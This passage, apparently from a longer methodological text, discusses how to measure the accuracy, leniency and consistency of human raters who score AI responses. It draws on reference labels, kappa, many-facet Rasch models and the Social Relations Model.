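The hardest objection to answer is that the concept and the procedure don't match, because it applies whenever the reference rating is somebody's opinion. It doesn't apply to some AI responses, because they contain claims that can be checked.

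### Reference scores for AI responses

An answer key is the most reliable reference for the correct rating. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice and trivia questions with known answers. People saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models, now old, were right on 50% to 63% of the selected questions.

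The answer key showed that participants overestimated how often the models were right, which corresponds to an elevation error. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer at least 75% of the time. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations. However, most prompts don't have an answer key, and a key can't be used to test whether a rater recognizes a clear explanation or a considerate tone.

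For claims without an answer key, developers usually turn to more qualified people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected reference labels from "high quality human raters" for 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. They used single sentences because good labels for whole responses are harder to obtain. They then had 475 people recruited through Prolific check the sentences using online research. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker matched them 87.7% of the time.

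The scoring rules affect these figures. The form had several verdicts, but the analysis reduced them to "accurate" and "inaccurate", counting "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate. It marked "can't confidently assess" as wrong regardless of the reference rating. Some of the 24.9% error may therefore be raters admitting uncertainty, which a developer would probably prefer to a confident mistake. Accuracy was also higher, at 82.7%, in a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice.

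Experts can also supply reference ratings for qualities such as completeness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts write the standards and a largely separate group of experienced professionals, such as tenured scholars and veteran journalists, applies them to AI responses. When the professionals disagree, a senior expert decides, so the "consensus" on the most disputed responses is one person's judgment. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the developers revise it. Comparing a rater's scores with the resulting ones can show that the rater misses things specialists would notice, but it can't reveal a mistake the specialists share.

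*Play Favorites* (2025) reports a more routine check. Three trained, in-house annotators rated each AI response, and a more experienced team separately rated a random sample of 210 responses. The annotators matched the experienced team at least 84% of the time on every dimension and 91% on average. Both teams used the same guidelines, so the 91% measures how well the annotators apply the guidelines, not whether the guidelines describe a good response.

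Only some dimensions need an expert rater. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people who evaluated health chatbots said accuracy was hard to judge but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. The paper recommends a separate expert rubric for accuracy and safety. The intended users may be a better reference for clarity than a doctor, because a doctor can follow explanations that a patient can't.

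Some developers use AI models as the experts. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own output, took its reference labels from a panel of AI judges. Human evaluators agreed with the panel 80.2% of the time overall, but only 43.8% on the cases the panel had classed as biased. Those cases were the most relevant to the study, so the overall figure made the labels look more reliable than they were.

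### The average of many raters

Averaging is cheaper than hiring experts. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) explains that a composite of several judges has less random error than one judge and is more valid. But averaging only removes errors that differ between raters. Suppose each rater's error on a response is the sum of a shared part, b, and a personal part with variance σ², and the personal parts are independent. The mean squared error of an average over k raters is then

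b² + σ²/k

With b = 1 and σ² = 2.25, the error is 3.25 for one rater, 1.25 for nine, and 1.02 for a hundred, and adding more raters never brings it below 1.

Jain and colleagues had about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. Errors in the reference labels would also produce a shortfall, since a majority that is right about a mislabeled sentence counts as wrong.

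Treating the average rating as correct also hides the error raters share. If most raters score confident but wrong answers one point too high, a typical rater appears to have no error when compared with the group average, while a rater who isn't fooled appears one point too severe. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that, over three rounds of evaluating AI answers, evaluators tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Someone who opened the links and lowered the score because the sources weren't credible would look like the least accurate member of that group.

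### Pairs with a built-in difference

Researchers can also create a reference by damaging a good response in a known way. The original is then the correct choice, and they check whether raters choose it. This can expose a mistake that every rater makes, because the reference doesn't depend on the raters' votes.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), a test for AI models that judge answers about long videos, includes pairs of answers in which one is meant to be better. Three people judged each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their choices matched the intended answer. Software found the relevant moments in the videos and underlined the differences between the answers for them, so people who had to find the differences themselves would probably do worse.

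In five pairs, the majority chose the other answer. Either two or more people were wrong or the intended answer was not better, and the votes don't show which. The paper used the votes to check the pairs, but the same figures would measure the raters' accuracy if the intended answers were known to be better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a similar comparison. When people preferred one of two AI answers, their choice matched an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 cases (72%). The paper treats this as support for the AI judge. If the AI judge were the reference, the same figure would be a mediocre result for the people.

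Researchers can also plant errors to measure how often raters miss problems and how often they object without cause. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, including 26 that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The catch rate therefore depends on how obvious the planted errors are, and a developer who plants only blatant ones will overestimate how often raters catch errors.

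An answer key made this way is also incomplete, because its creator knows only about the planted error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) asked AI judges to find factual errors in answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. People then reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the key was wrong, and one was unclear. Human raters graded against such a key could also be marked wrong for finding real errors that it leaves out.

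### Judging raters without a reference

Because reference scores are expensive, researchers have often looked for signs of inaccuracy in the ratings themselves. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), research on performance appraisal long focused on reducing "rating errors", on the assumption that this would improve accuracy. These errors were suspicious patterns in the scores, such as leniency (high average scores), range restriction (scores close together) and halo (scores on separate dimensions that rise and fall together).

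Murphy and Balzer tested the assumption in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989). They pooled 10 studies with 1,096 participants and compared these patterns with Cronbach's four accuracy measures. The average correlation was 0.05, so the patterns explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was weak across settings, reaching only 0.11 at the 90th percentile, even after statistical corrections that usually make correlations larger. Murphy and Balzer advised against using the patterns as indirect measures of accuracy.

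All of this evidence is about job performance, but the likely reasons also apply to AI ratings. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found that the most common test for leniency was whether a rater's average was above the midpoint of the scale. That test only works if the average employee deserves a middling score, but employers select and train people to do better than that. AI developers do the same with their models. If a chatbot's responses deserve an average of 6 on a seven-point scale, a rater who averages 6 will be judged lenient, while one who averages 4 will pass despite being two points too severe.

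Halo has the same problem, because separate qualities often go together. A response that misunderstands the question will probably be both irrelevant and incomplete. Borman built realistic correlations between skills into his scripts, so a student whose ratings showed none would have been wrong. Similar scores for different responses can also be right, if the responses are similar or the rater is sensibly hedging. Saal and colleagues found four different ways of calculating halo, so the same ratings could show halo by one measure but not by another.

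Suspicious rating patterns are still worth checking. A rater who gives everything a 7 may have stopped reading, and comparing a few of their ratings against a reference takes little effort.

AI projects more often rely on agreement between raters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes agreement as a measure of consistency and warns that the raw percentage can overstate reliability, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

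κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people reviewed the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as customer service requests. The reviewers agreed 84.2% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task correctly, and kappa was 0.686. Their agreement on whether it had followed company policy eventually reached 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.306. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 50% for correctness and 63% for policy, where both reviewers had become more inclined to answer "compliant".

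Disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be, although neither statistic measures accuracy. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, exactly one person is wrong each time two people disagree. With 25.8% disagreement, their average accuracy can't exceed 87.1%. Even if one of them were right every time, kappa would not show which one.

High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses. The average correlation between any two raters was 0.967, and the reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996. Nine more people like them would almost certainly produce the same average scores, so the average is a stable reference. But it would be just as stable if all the raters believed the same myth.

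How often unanimous raters are wrong depends on the task. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) compared crowd workers' classifications of user comments, not AI responses, with a reference. In the phase with the worst result, labels that all six workers agreed on were wrong about 15% of the time.

### When there may be no correct rating

A more fundamental objection is that some outputs have no correct rating. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help them decline a wedding invitation. One rater may prefer a short, warm note and another a full explanation, and neither has made a mistake.

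*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) argues that some questions have more than one correct response, so differences between raters can be useful information as well as error. The usual rating format makes the two hard to separate, because a rater who would accept either wedding note but has to pick one leaves the same record as a rater who finds the other note unacceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that a forced choice can lose information in this way even if raters make no errors. If raters instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, a judgment can count as correct when it falls within that set.

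The objection limits where the word "accuracy" applies, but doesn't rule out measuring it. The word applies most clearly to facts. Two raters may reasonably differ over the tone of the wedding note, but if the note gives the wrong date, a rater who says the date is right has made an error. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) separates the two kinds of judgment in its reference labels. Annotators decide whether each of two responses is correct and which one they prefer. If only one is correct, the pair tests whether a judge recognizes correctness; otherwise, it tests only agreement with human preference.

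A rubric, a written set of scoring rules, also makes accuracy meaningful. If the rules require brevity, a rater who rewards the long explanation has applied them wrongly, even if the rater prefers long explanations. But rules settle only the cases they clearly cover. The two reviewers with a kappa of 0.306 were reading the same policy document, and such low agreement may result from faults in the document as much as from reviewers' mistakes.

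When no fact or rule determines the correct rating, a rating can still misrepresent the rater's own view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to compare the same AI responses again after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that each person had a stable preference and reported it independently each time, a "much better" choice matched that preference about 85% of the time and a "slightly better" choice about 71%. So on matters of taste, some of the variation is probably error by the rater's own standard, and this error is more common when the preference is weak.

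Repeating the question is only a rough test of a rater's considered view, because the rater can make the same careless choice twice or change their mind for good reasons. A better test would be to point out a fact the rater may have missed and ask again. If a rater prefers a response because of a false claim and changes their choice on learning the truth, the first choice was a mistake. If they keep their choice knowing all the relevant facts, it probably reflects a difference in values.

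For such differences, the group average only describes the group. Cronbach's formulas still produce four numbers, but an "elevation error" of one point would just mean that the rater is harder to please than most people. Calling this an error requires a reason why the majority's standard is right. Jain and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may already be an area where nobody has a good way to obtain reference labels.

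## Overall leniency and use of the scale

A lenient rater's scores are consistently too high, and a severe rater's are consistently too low. In language testing, the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) allows leniency to be judged against either reference scores or other raters' scores. With reference scores, leniency is the difference between the rater's mean score and the mean reference score, and Cronbach's elevation term is the square of that difference. Comparing raters with each other can't show whether the whole group is too lenient, and all the estimates below for raters of AI outputs come from such comparisons.

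### What leniency is not

A rater's average depends on the quality of the essays as well as the rater's leniency, so two raters with similar averages may not be equally lenient. The Council of Europe guide describes an exam in German as a foreign language in which 18 trained raters scored essays on four levels, numbered 2 to 5. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average, 3.48 and 3.45, but rater 10 had been generous to weaker essays and rater 14 had been strict with better ones. After adjusting for the difference in essays, the guide estimates that rater 10 would give an average essay 3.94 and rater 14 would give it 3.15.

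Disagreements that are all in the same direction are better evidence that one rater is more lenient. Raters 3 and 13 both graded 21 of the essays and gave the same level to only five. Rater 3 gave the other 16 a higher level than rater 13 did, sometimes by two levels. They ranked the essays fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.66, so they disagreed mostly about how high to score and not about which essays were better.

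Centrality is the habit of using only the middle of the scale, such as giving only 3s, 4s and 5s on a seven-point form. It is easy to mistake for severity when most responses are good. A rater with this habit will score excellent responses two points too low, as a severe rater might, but will also score terrible responses two points too high. A developer whose chatbot rarely writes anything terrible may therefore need to add some bad responses to tell whether a rater is severe or just avoids the ends of the scale.

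The number of options also matters. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, associate scales with a midpoint with central tendency, and scales without one with forced choices and polarization. They also propose a way to separate a rater's use of the scale from the rater's judgment. For each score, they take the items the rater gave that score and calculate the share that a reference, such as a panel of trained raters, classes as unsafe. If that share rises with the score, the rater's scores carry information about harm, even if the rater uses only a narrow part of the scale.

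Leniency also differs from favoring one kind of response. A lenient rater adds a point to every response, which doesn't change which of two responses the rater prefers. Adding a point only to responses that open with a compliment can change the preference.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for estimating severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is anything that might systematically influence a score. With responses, quality dimensions and raters as facets, the model is

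log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − dimension difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is the log odds of the higher score over the lower one, measured in logits. Quality is a property of the response. Dimension difficulty is higher for dimensions on which good scores are hard to get, which may include factual accuracy. Rater severity is higher for raters who give lower scores to the same work. The threshold is the extra difficulty of a particular step on the scale, since moving from 6 to 7 may be harder than moving from 4 to 5.

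Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.4. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of giving a 6 rather than a 5 are 0.6, so when the rater gives one of those two scores, it is a 6 about 65% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.4 and the figure drops to 40%. Fitting the model means finding the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed scores most probable.

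If each rater has separate thresholds, the model can also detect centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Widely spaced thresholds are a sign of it. On a three-point scale, if quality, difficulty and severity cancel out for a response, a rater with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 gives it the middle score 45% of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −2 and 2 does so 79% of the time.

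All of this requires some overlap in the responses that raters grade. If one rater averages 6 on one set of responses and another averages 5 on a different set, the first rater may be more lenient or may have received better responses. The scores fit both explanations equally well, because adding one logit to a rater's severity and one logit to the quality of every response that only this rater graded leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Shared responses make it possible to compare the raters' severity, because the quality of those responses is the same for both. The link can be indirect. In the German exam, two raters graded each essay, and an extra rater graded two essays from each of the other 17 raters, which linked all 18. Assigning responses at random is a weaker substitute. It makes the raters' batches similar on average, but when batches are small, chance differences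 in quality can still be mistaken for differences in severity.

The severities are relative even when the overlap is perfect. The guide sets the average severity of its raters to zero, as did Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, for eight people who had rated machine-written news summaries. If every rater is too generous by the same amount, the average severity is still zero and the quality estimates are too high. To measure severity relative to the truth, a developer has to fix the quality of some responses at their reference values before fitting the rest. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did something similar for nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness, fixing the comments' scores at values estimated from human ratings. This put the models' severities on the human scale, so they show only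 how the models differ from people.

### The raters of OpenAI's summaries

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's summarization project (Stiennon and colleagues). Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 model configurations, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The raters used the same four seven-point scales as for the project's Reddit summaries. The data set contains 6,312 ratings.

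Agreement between raters was poor to moderate. For the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for content coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because raters gave the top score so often. Their factual accuracy scores were identical 68.5% of the time, but with so many 7s, much of that agreement counts as chance. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have deserved these scores, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

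Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. The raw scores of these last three also lack the usual cluster at 7, so the evidence of their severity doesn't depend entirely on the model.

Rater 10 stood out most, with very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources, a sign of centrality. The paper describes raters who avoid the ends of the scale as having thresholds close together, but its index treats wide spacing as centrality, which agrees with the arithmetic above. In data with so many 7s, a rater who avoids the top score will also look severe, so this rater's apparent severity and centrality may be the same fault.

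The adjustment changed the ranking of the sources. By raw average, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, ranked first. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries of news articles came second, and a model of the same size trained with human feedback came third. A simpler statistical model with no rater terms moved the human-feedback model up to second. Under the many-facet model, two human-feedback models, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. Models that were only pretrained stayed near the bottom in all three rankings.

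Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources looked strong only because their raters were lenient, and that others looked weaker than they were because their raters were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale. For the larger human-feedback model, they point to severe scoring and to rater 10's tendency to score near the middle. If they are right, the raw scores understated how well human feedback had worked.

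### Whether the new ranking holds

The new ranking is much less certain than the finding that the raters differed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, then compared the average quality estimates across models. Each model needs its own zero point. If a model sets the average severity of its raters to zero, a source that happened to get severe raters will get quality estimates that are too low, because the adjustment does not correct for differences in average rater severity between sources.

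Sachdeva and Boudol faced the same problem with only two scales, one based on human ratings and one on language models' ratings. They note that positions on separately fitted scales can't be compared directly, although distances within each scale can, so they shifted one scale until a question common to both had the same difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step for their 19 scales. They warn that raw averages and model estimates are in different units and that only the rankings are comparable. But ranking the sources by their model estimates assumes that all 19 lie on one scale.

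Separate fits also discard most of the overlap. Most raters who took on an article scored all 19 summaries of it, so a single model covering every source can link the sources well. Within one source, raters are connected only by summaries that two or more of them scored. There were 371 of these, or about 20 per source, and connecting 15 raters in pairs takes at least 14. Each separate fit also has only about 22 ratings per rater (6,312 ratings over 19 sources and 15 raters) from which to estimate a severity and six thresholds.

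The design also casts doubt on the explanation. If a rater scores all 19 summaries of an article, that rater's leniency raises all 19 sources by about the same amount and can't change their order. Severity could reorder the sources only to the extent that raters departed from this pattern. Centrality could affect the order more, because a rater who never gives a 7 takes more points from the best summaries than from mediocre ones. The logit scale might also contribute, since it stretches differences near the top, where most of these scores lie. The paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

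Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with the source as an extra facet but could not estimate it, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one source. Adding a logit to a source and subtracting it from each of its summaries does not change the model's predictions, so the estimates are not unique without a further constraint. A simpler test would be to fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, leave the source out, and average the quality estimates by source afterwards. If the two human-feedback models still ranked highest, the result would be much more convincing.

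The paper calls its results a proof of concept and not a definitive analysis, which seems right. The results are a good reason to look at rater 10's work, but not yet a reason to believe that the human-feedback models beat the human writers.

### Raters of chatbot safety and AI interviews

Raters of AI safety can differ even more widely. In December 2025, Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, reanalyzed part of DICES, a public collection of safety ratings. They used a version in which 123 raters of varied gender and ethnicity each judged the same 350 conversations, where people tried to provoke a language model into unsafe replies. Niu and colleagues drew five raters and 100 conversations at random. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about each conversation, such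 as whether it contained bias or misinformation.

The five raters' severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66, a range of 2.49 logits. For the same conversation and question, the odds of choosing the more harmful of two neighboring answers were therefore about 12 times as high for the rater at one extreme as for the rater at the other. Pairs of raters gave identical answers between 28% and 63% of the time, although each rater was reasonably consistent.

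The word "severe" is misleading here because in the model it describes a rater who gives low scores, and on this form a low score means no harm. Rater 5, the most "severe" of the five, found almost nothing wrong and was the most lenient toward the AI. Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech scale has the same reversal. Anyone who uses these estimates to pick strict safety raters needs to check which end of the scale indicates harm to avoid picking lenient ones.

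The five also underused the middle of the scale, the opposite of centrality. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so their most likely answer went straight from "no" to "yes". Niu and colleagues suggest dropping the middle option or defining it better.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 2.49 logits. Five people are a small sample of 123. The six questions also didn't measure a single kind of harm. Raters agreed moderately well about political affiliation but hardly at all about whether a conversation broke policy guidelines, so one severity estimate per person is a crude summary. Niu and colleagues also think the differences may reflect legitimate disagreement about harm, in which case correcting them would remove the range of views that DICES was created to record.

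For routine quality checks, the best recent estimate of how much reviewers differ in leniency comes from Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*. Three reviewers watched recordings of Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1, and scored 2,611 interviews on nine aspects, including latency, speech pacing and audio quality. Reviewer B scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A across the nine batches they shared, and the gap in individual batches ranged from 0.53 to 0.90. The comparison assumes that neither reviewer got the harder interviews within a batch.

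Subtracting one constant from reviewer B's scores would leave errors on most of the nine aspects, because the gap between B and reviewer A varied by aspect. It was 1.40 standard deviations for latency and close to zero for whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito observe that the reviewers diverged on judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on whether something had happened. B was also more lenient than A about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%.

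### When leniency changes a decision

Leniency matters most when scores are compared with a fixed cutoff. Suppose a developer keeps responses that score 6 or 7 as training examples, and that out of 100 responses, 10 deserve a 7, 25 deserve a 6 and 30 deserve a 5. Three raters agree completely about which responses are better, but one is accurate, one is a point too lenient and one is a point too severe. The developer keeps 35 responses using the accurate rater's scores, 65 using the lenient rater's, including all 30 that deserve a 5, and 10 using the severe rater's.

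Leniency also matters when one system's outputs go to more lenient raters than another's. Suppose two systems each produce 100 responses, and every response deserves a 5. One rater is always a point too lenient and gives 6s, and another is always a point too severe and gives 4s. The lenient rater happens to get 75 of system A's responses and only 25 of system B's.

| | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Average |
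|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75 responses, all scored 6 | 25 responses, all scored 4 | 5.5 |
| System B | 25 responses, all scored 6 | 75 responses, all scored 4 | 4.5 |

System A appears to be one point better. This false difference equals the two-point gap between the raters times the 50-percentage-point difference in the lenient rater's share, or 2 × 0.5. Collecting 10,000 responses with the same split would give the same one-point difference with a smaller margin of error, so the mistake would look more certain.

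Comparing the systems within each rater's scores solves the problem. The lenient rater gave both systems 6 and the severe rater gave both 4, so the difference is zero for each rater. This comparison is possible only because both raters graded both systems. If the lenient rater had graded only A and the severe rater only B, A would have appeared two points better, and no one could have told from the scores that the raters caused the difference.

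The same thing can happen over time when the pool of raters changes. At micro1, reviewer A worked alone until the stricter reviewer B joined on May 21. Between the batches of May 9 and August 10, Zara's average score rose by 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.48. Over the whole period from March to August, the raw trend was essentially flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, which supports the adjustment without depending on it. But this can't rule out that both reviewers gradually became more generous, which would also make Zara appear to improve. The mix of candidates also changed during those months, and the data come from one firm.

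Whole groups of graders can differ in severity. *Consistency Analysis of Assessment Boards in University Entrance Examinations in Spain* found that average severity in the Valencian language exam was 0.71 logits higher at one university than at another, and that students gained or lost depending on their board. An AI developer takes the same risk by having one contractor's staff grade last year's model and another's grade this year's.

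Adjusting for severity doesn't make two pools of raters interchangeable, because people can be equally strict and still value different things. Cong and colleagues fitted the many-facet model to all eight of their human raters, three experts and five crowd workers, and then to the experts alone. The full group's quality estimates correlated at 0.41 with those from a panel of seven AI judges, while the estimates from the experts alone correlated at 0.69. Both fits adjusted for individual severity, so the difference must come from something else in how the crowd workers and experts judged the summaries.

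## Differentiation between responses and between dimensions

A rater whose average score is right can still be no help in choosing between two responses. Some raters give nearly every response the same score. Some use the whole scale, but their scores have little to do with quality. Others rank responses well overall but show what psychologists call halo. They give each response almost the same score for accuracy, clarity and tone, so you can't tell from the scores when an answer is clear but wrong.

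In Cronbach's scheme, a poor spread or a poor ranking raises differential elevation error, while halo mostly raises differential accuracy error. Computing either error requires reference scores, which most AI projects have for only a few responses. However, projects often have several people's scores for the same responses, and can learn a good deal from these without reference scores.

### The Social Relations Model

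Kenny (2021) dates the Social Relations Model to the late 1970s, when he and Larry La Voie developed it to study how people see one another. They named it after a Harvard department that no longer exists. The model splits a judgment into parts. In an example from Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, Dave's opinion of Beyoncé's talent combines how talented Dave thinks singers are, how talented fans in general think Beyoncé is, and whatever is peculiar to Dave's view of Beyoncé. For AI ratings, the equivalent is

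score = overall average + rater effect + response effect + rater-by-response effect

The rater effect is the rater's leniency compared with the other raters. The response effect is how far the response's average score is above or below the overall average. The rater-by-response effect is what remains. Suppose three raters score three answers about getting red wine out of a wool carpet.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Average |
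|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Rater 1 gave B a 7. The overall average accounts for 5 of those points and rater 1's leniency for 1. B's response effect is zero, so the last point is a rater-by-response effect, rater 1's particular liking for B. Rater 3 is harsh, but all of rater 3's rater-by-response effects are zero, so the scores match the group's ranking. When one rater compares two responses, the rater effect (leniency or harshness) cancels out, but the rater-by-response effects remain, which is why rater 1 prefers B to A when the others prefer A.

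The response effect measures what raters agree on, which may not be quality. If all three raters missed that the bleach recommended in A would dissolve the wool, A would still have the highest response effect.

Kenny judges the importance of each part by how much it varies. If raters thought all responses were equally good, the response effects would all be zero, leaving no differences to agree about. In *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues measured these shares for first impressions of faces, using more than 660,000 ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. Differences between raters accounted for 22.8% of the variance, and differences between faces for 17.7%.

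Most of the rest was a mixture of personal taste and noise, which a single rating can't separate, so the researchers had 211 people rate 50 faces twice. Raters' stable individual reactions to particular faces explained 32% to 40% of the variance, depending on the trait. Much of what looks like noise in a single rating is thus an opinion the rater will give again. Kenny (2021) gives similar figures from other research on people, 42% for ratings of traits and 57% for liking. Choosing a favorite response is arguably closer to liking than to rating a trait, so personal taste may matter even more there than in trait ratings.

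The shares also depend on what people are judging. Faces explained from 6% to 71% of the variance, depending on the trait, and tended to explain more for traits that other participants expected to be easy to read from a face. If AI ratings follow the same pattern, raters should agree more about whether a response answered the question than about whether it was creative.

### Shared and peculiar distinctions

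The original model assumes that every rater spreads scores equally widely. Kenny, Goldring and Jung (2022), in *The Extended Social Relations Model*, dropped that assumption and introduced separate measures for each judge and each person judged. The most useful ones for AI ratings are:

| Term | Meaning for AI ratings |
|---|---|
| Dissimilation | The standard deviation of one rater's scores across responses |
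| Sensitivity | The slope linking the rater's scores to the responses' average scores, which shows how strongly the rater makes the distinctions others make |
| Differentiation | The standard deviation of what that slope leaves unexplained, which shows how far the rater makes distinctions of their own |
| Dissensus | How much raters' scores for one response vary |

Dissimilation is the easiest to compute and the easiest to misread. Suppose the responses' average scores have a standard deviation of 1. Rater P's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and rater Q's only 0.6, and both have a sensitivity of 0.5. The squared spread is the sum of a shared part and a peculiar part:

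dissimilation² = (sensitivity × standard deviation of the averages)² + differentiation²

P's differentiation is therefore 1.41 and Q's is 0.33. P's scores have a correlation of 0.33 with the group's averages, and Q's have a correlation of 0.83. A developer who removed raters for bunching their scores would lose Q and keep P, although Q orders the responses much more as the group does. (A modest spread can also be sensible hedging, as Cronbach's rule showed.)

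*Individual differences in dissimilation* (Carlson, Elsaadawy and colleagues, 2023) found that how widely people spread their scores in first impressions depended mostly on differentiation, the distinctions peculiar to each rater. In one study, 323 participants rated 30 photographed people on personality traits, and in another, 278 participants rated 90. The standardized weights for differentiation averaged 0.94 and 0.89 in the two studies, compared with 0.16 and 0.33 for sensitivity.

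Both habits were fairly stable across traits. Participants who made many peculiar distinctions on one trait tended to do so on others, with average correlations between traits of 0.76 and 0.78. For sensitivity, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.69. The analysis adjusted for participants' general tendency to give extreme answers, so differences in response style probably don't explain much of this stability. If raters of AI outputs are similar, a few dozen shared responses might be enough to identify those whose opinions other raters mostly don't share. But photographs contain very little information about personality, and raters who can read a full answer have more to agree on.

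High sensitivity does not mean that a rater is accurate. Raters' slopes are measured against the group's own averages, so they always average exactly 1. Errors the whole group makes therefore don't show up in the average slope, and a rater who avoids them may appear to have high differentiation.

### How many raters are enough

The variance shares determine how many raters a developer needs. Suppose responses account for 30% of the variance, raters for 25%, and everything else, including personal taste and noise, for 45%. If the developer only wants to rank the responses and the same k raters score all of them, leniency doesn't matter, and the reliability of the average score is

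relative reliability = V_response / (V_response + V_rest/k)

If the score itself matters, for example because the developer keeps every response above 6, differences in leniency count as error too:

absolute reliability = V_response / (V_response + (V_rater + V_rest)/k)

| Raters | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
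| 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

If each response goes to a different set of raters, the absolute column applies even for ranking, because one response may get a lenient group and another a severe one.

If all the effects are normally distributed, the reliability of 0.40 in this example means that one rater puts a random pair of responses in the same order as a very large panel would about 72% of the time. The average of five raters does so about 84% of the time. The same calculation can estimate reliability from how often raters agree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.65 for one rater and 0.90 for five. This conversion is rough because it ignores ties and assumes that disagreement follows the normal distributions.

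Reliability can fall even when the raters don't change, because a policy's responses to a prompt may become more alike as it improves. If the response variance in the example dropped from 30 to 10 and nothing else changed, one rater's reliability for ranking would fall from 0.40 to 0.18, and that of five raters from 0.77 to 0.53. A panel may therefore need more raters as the model improves.

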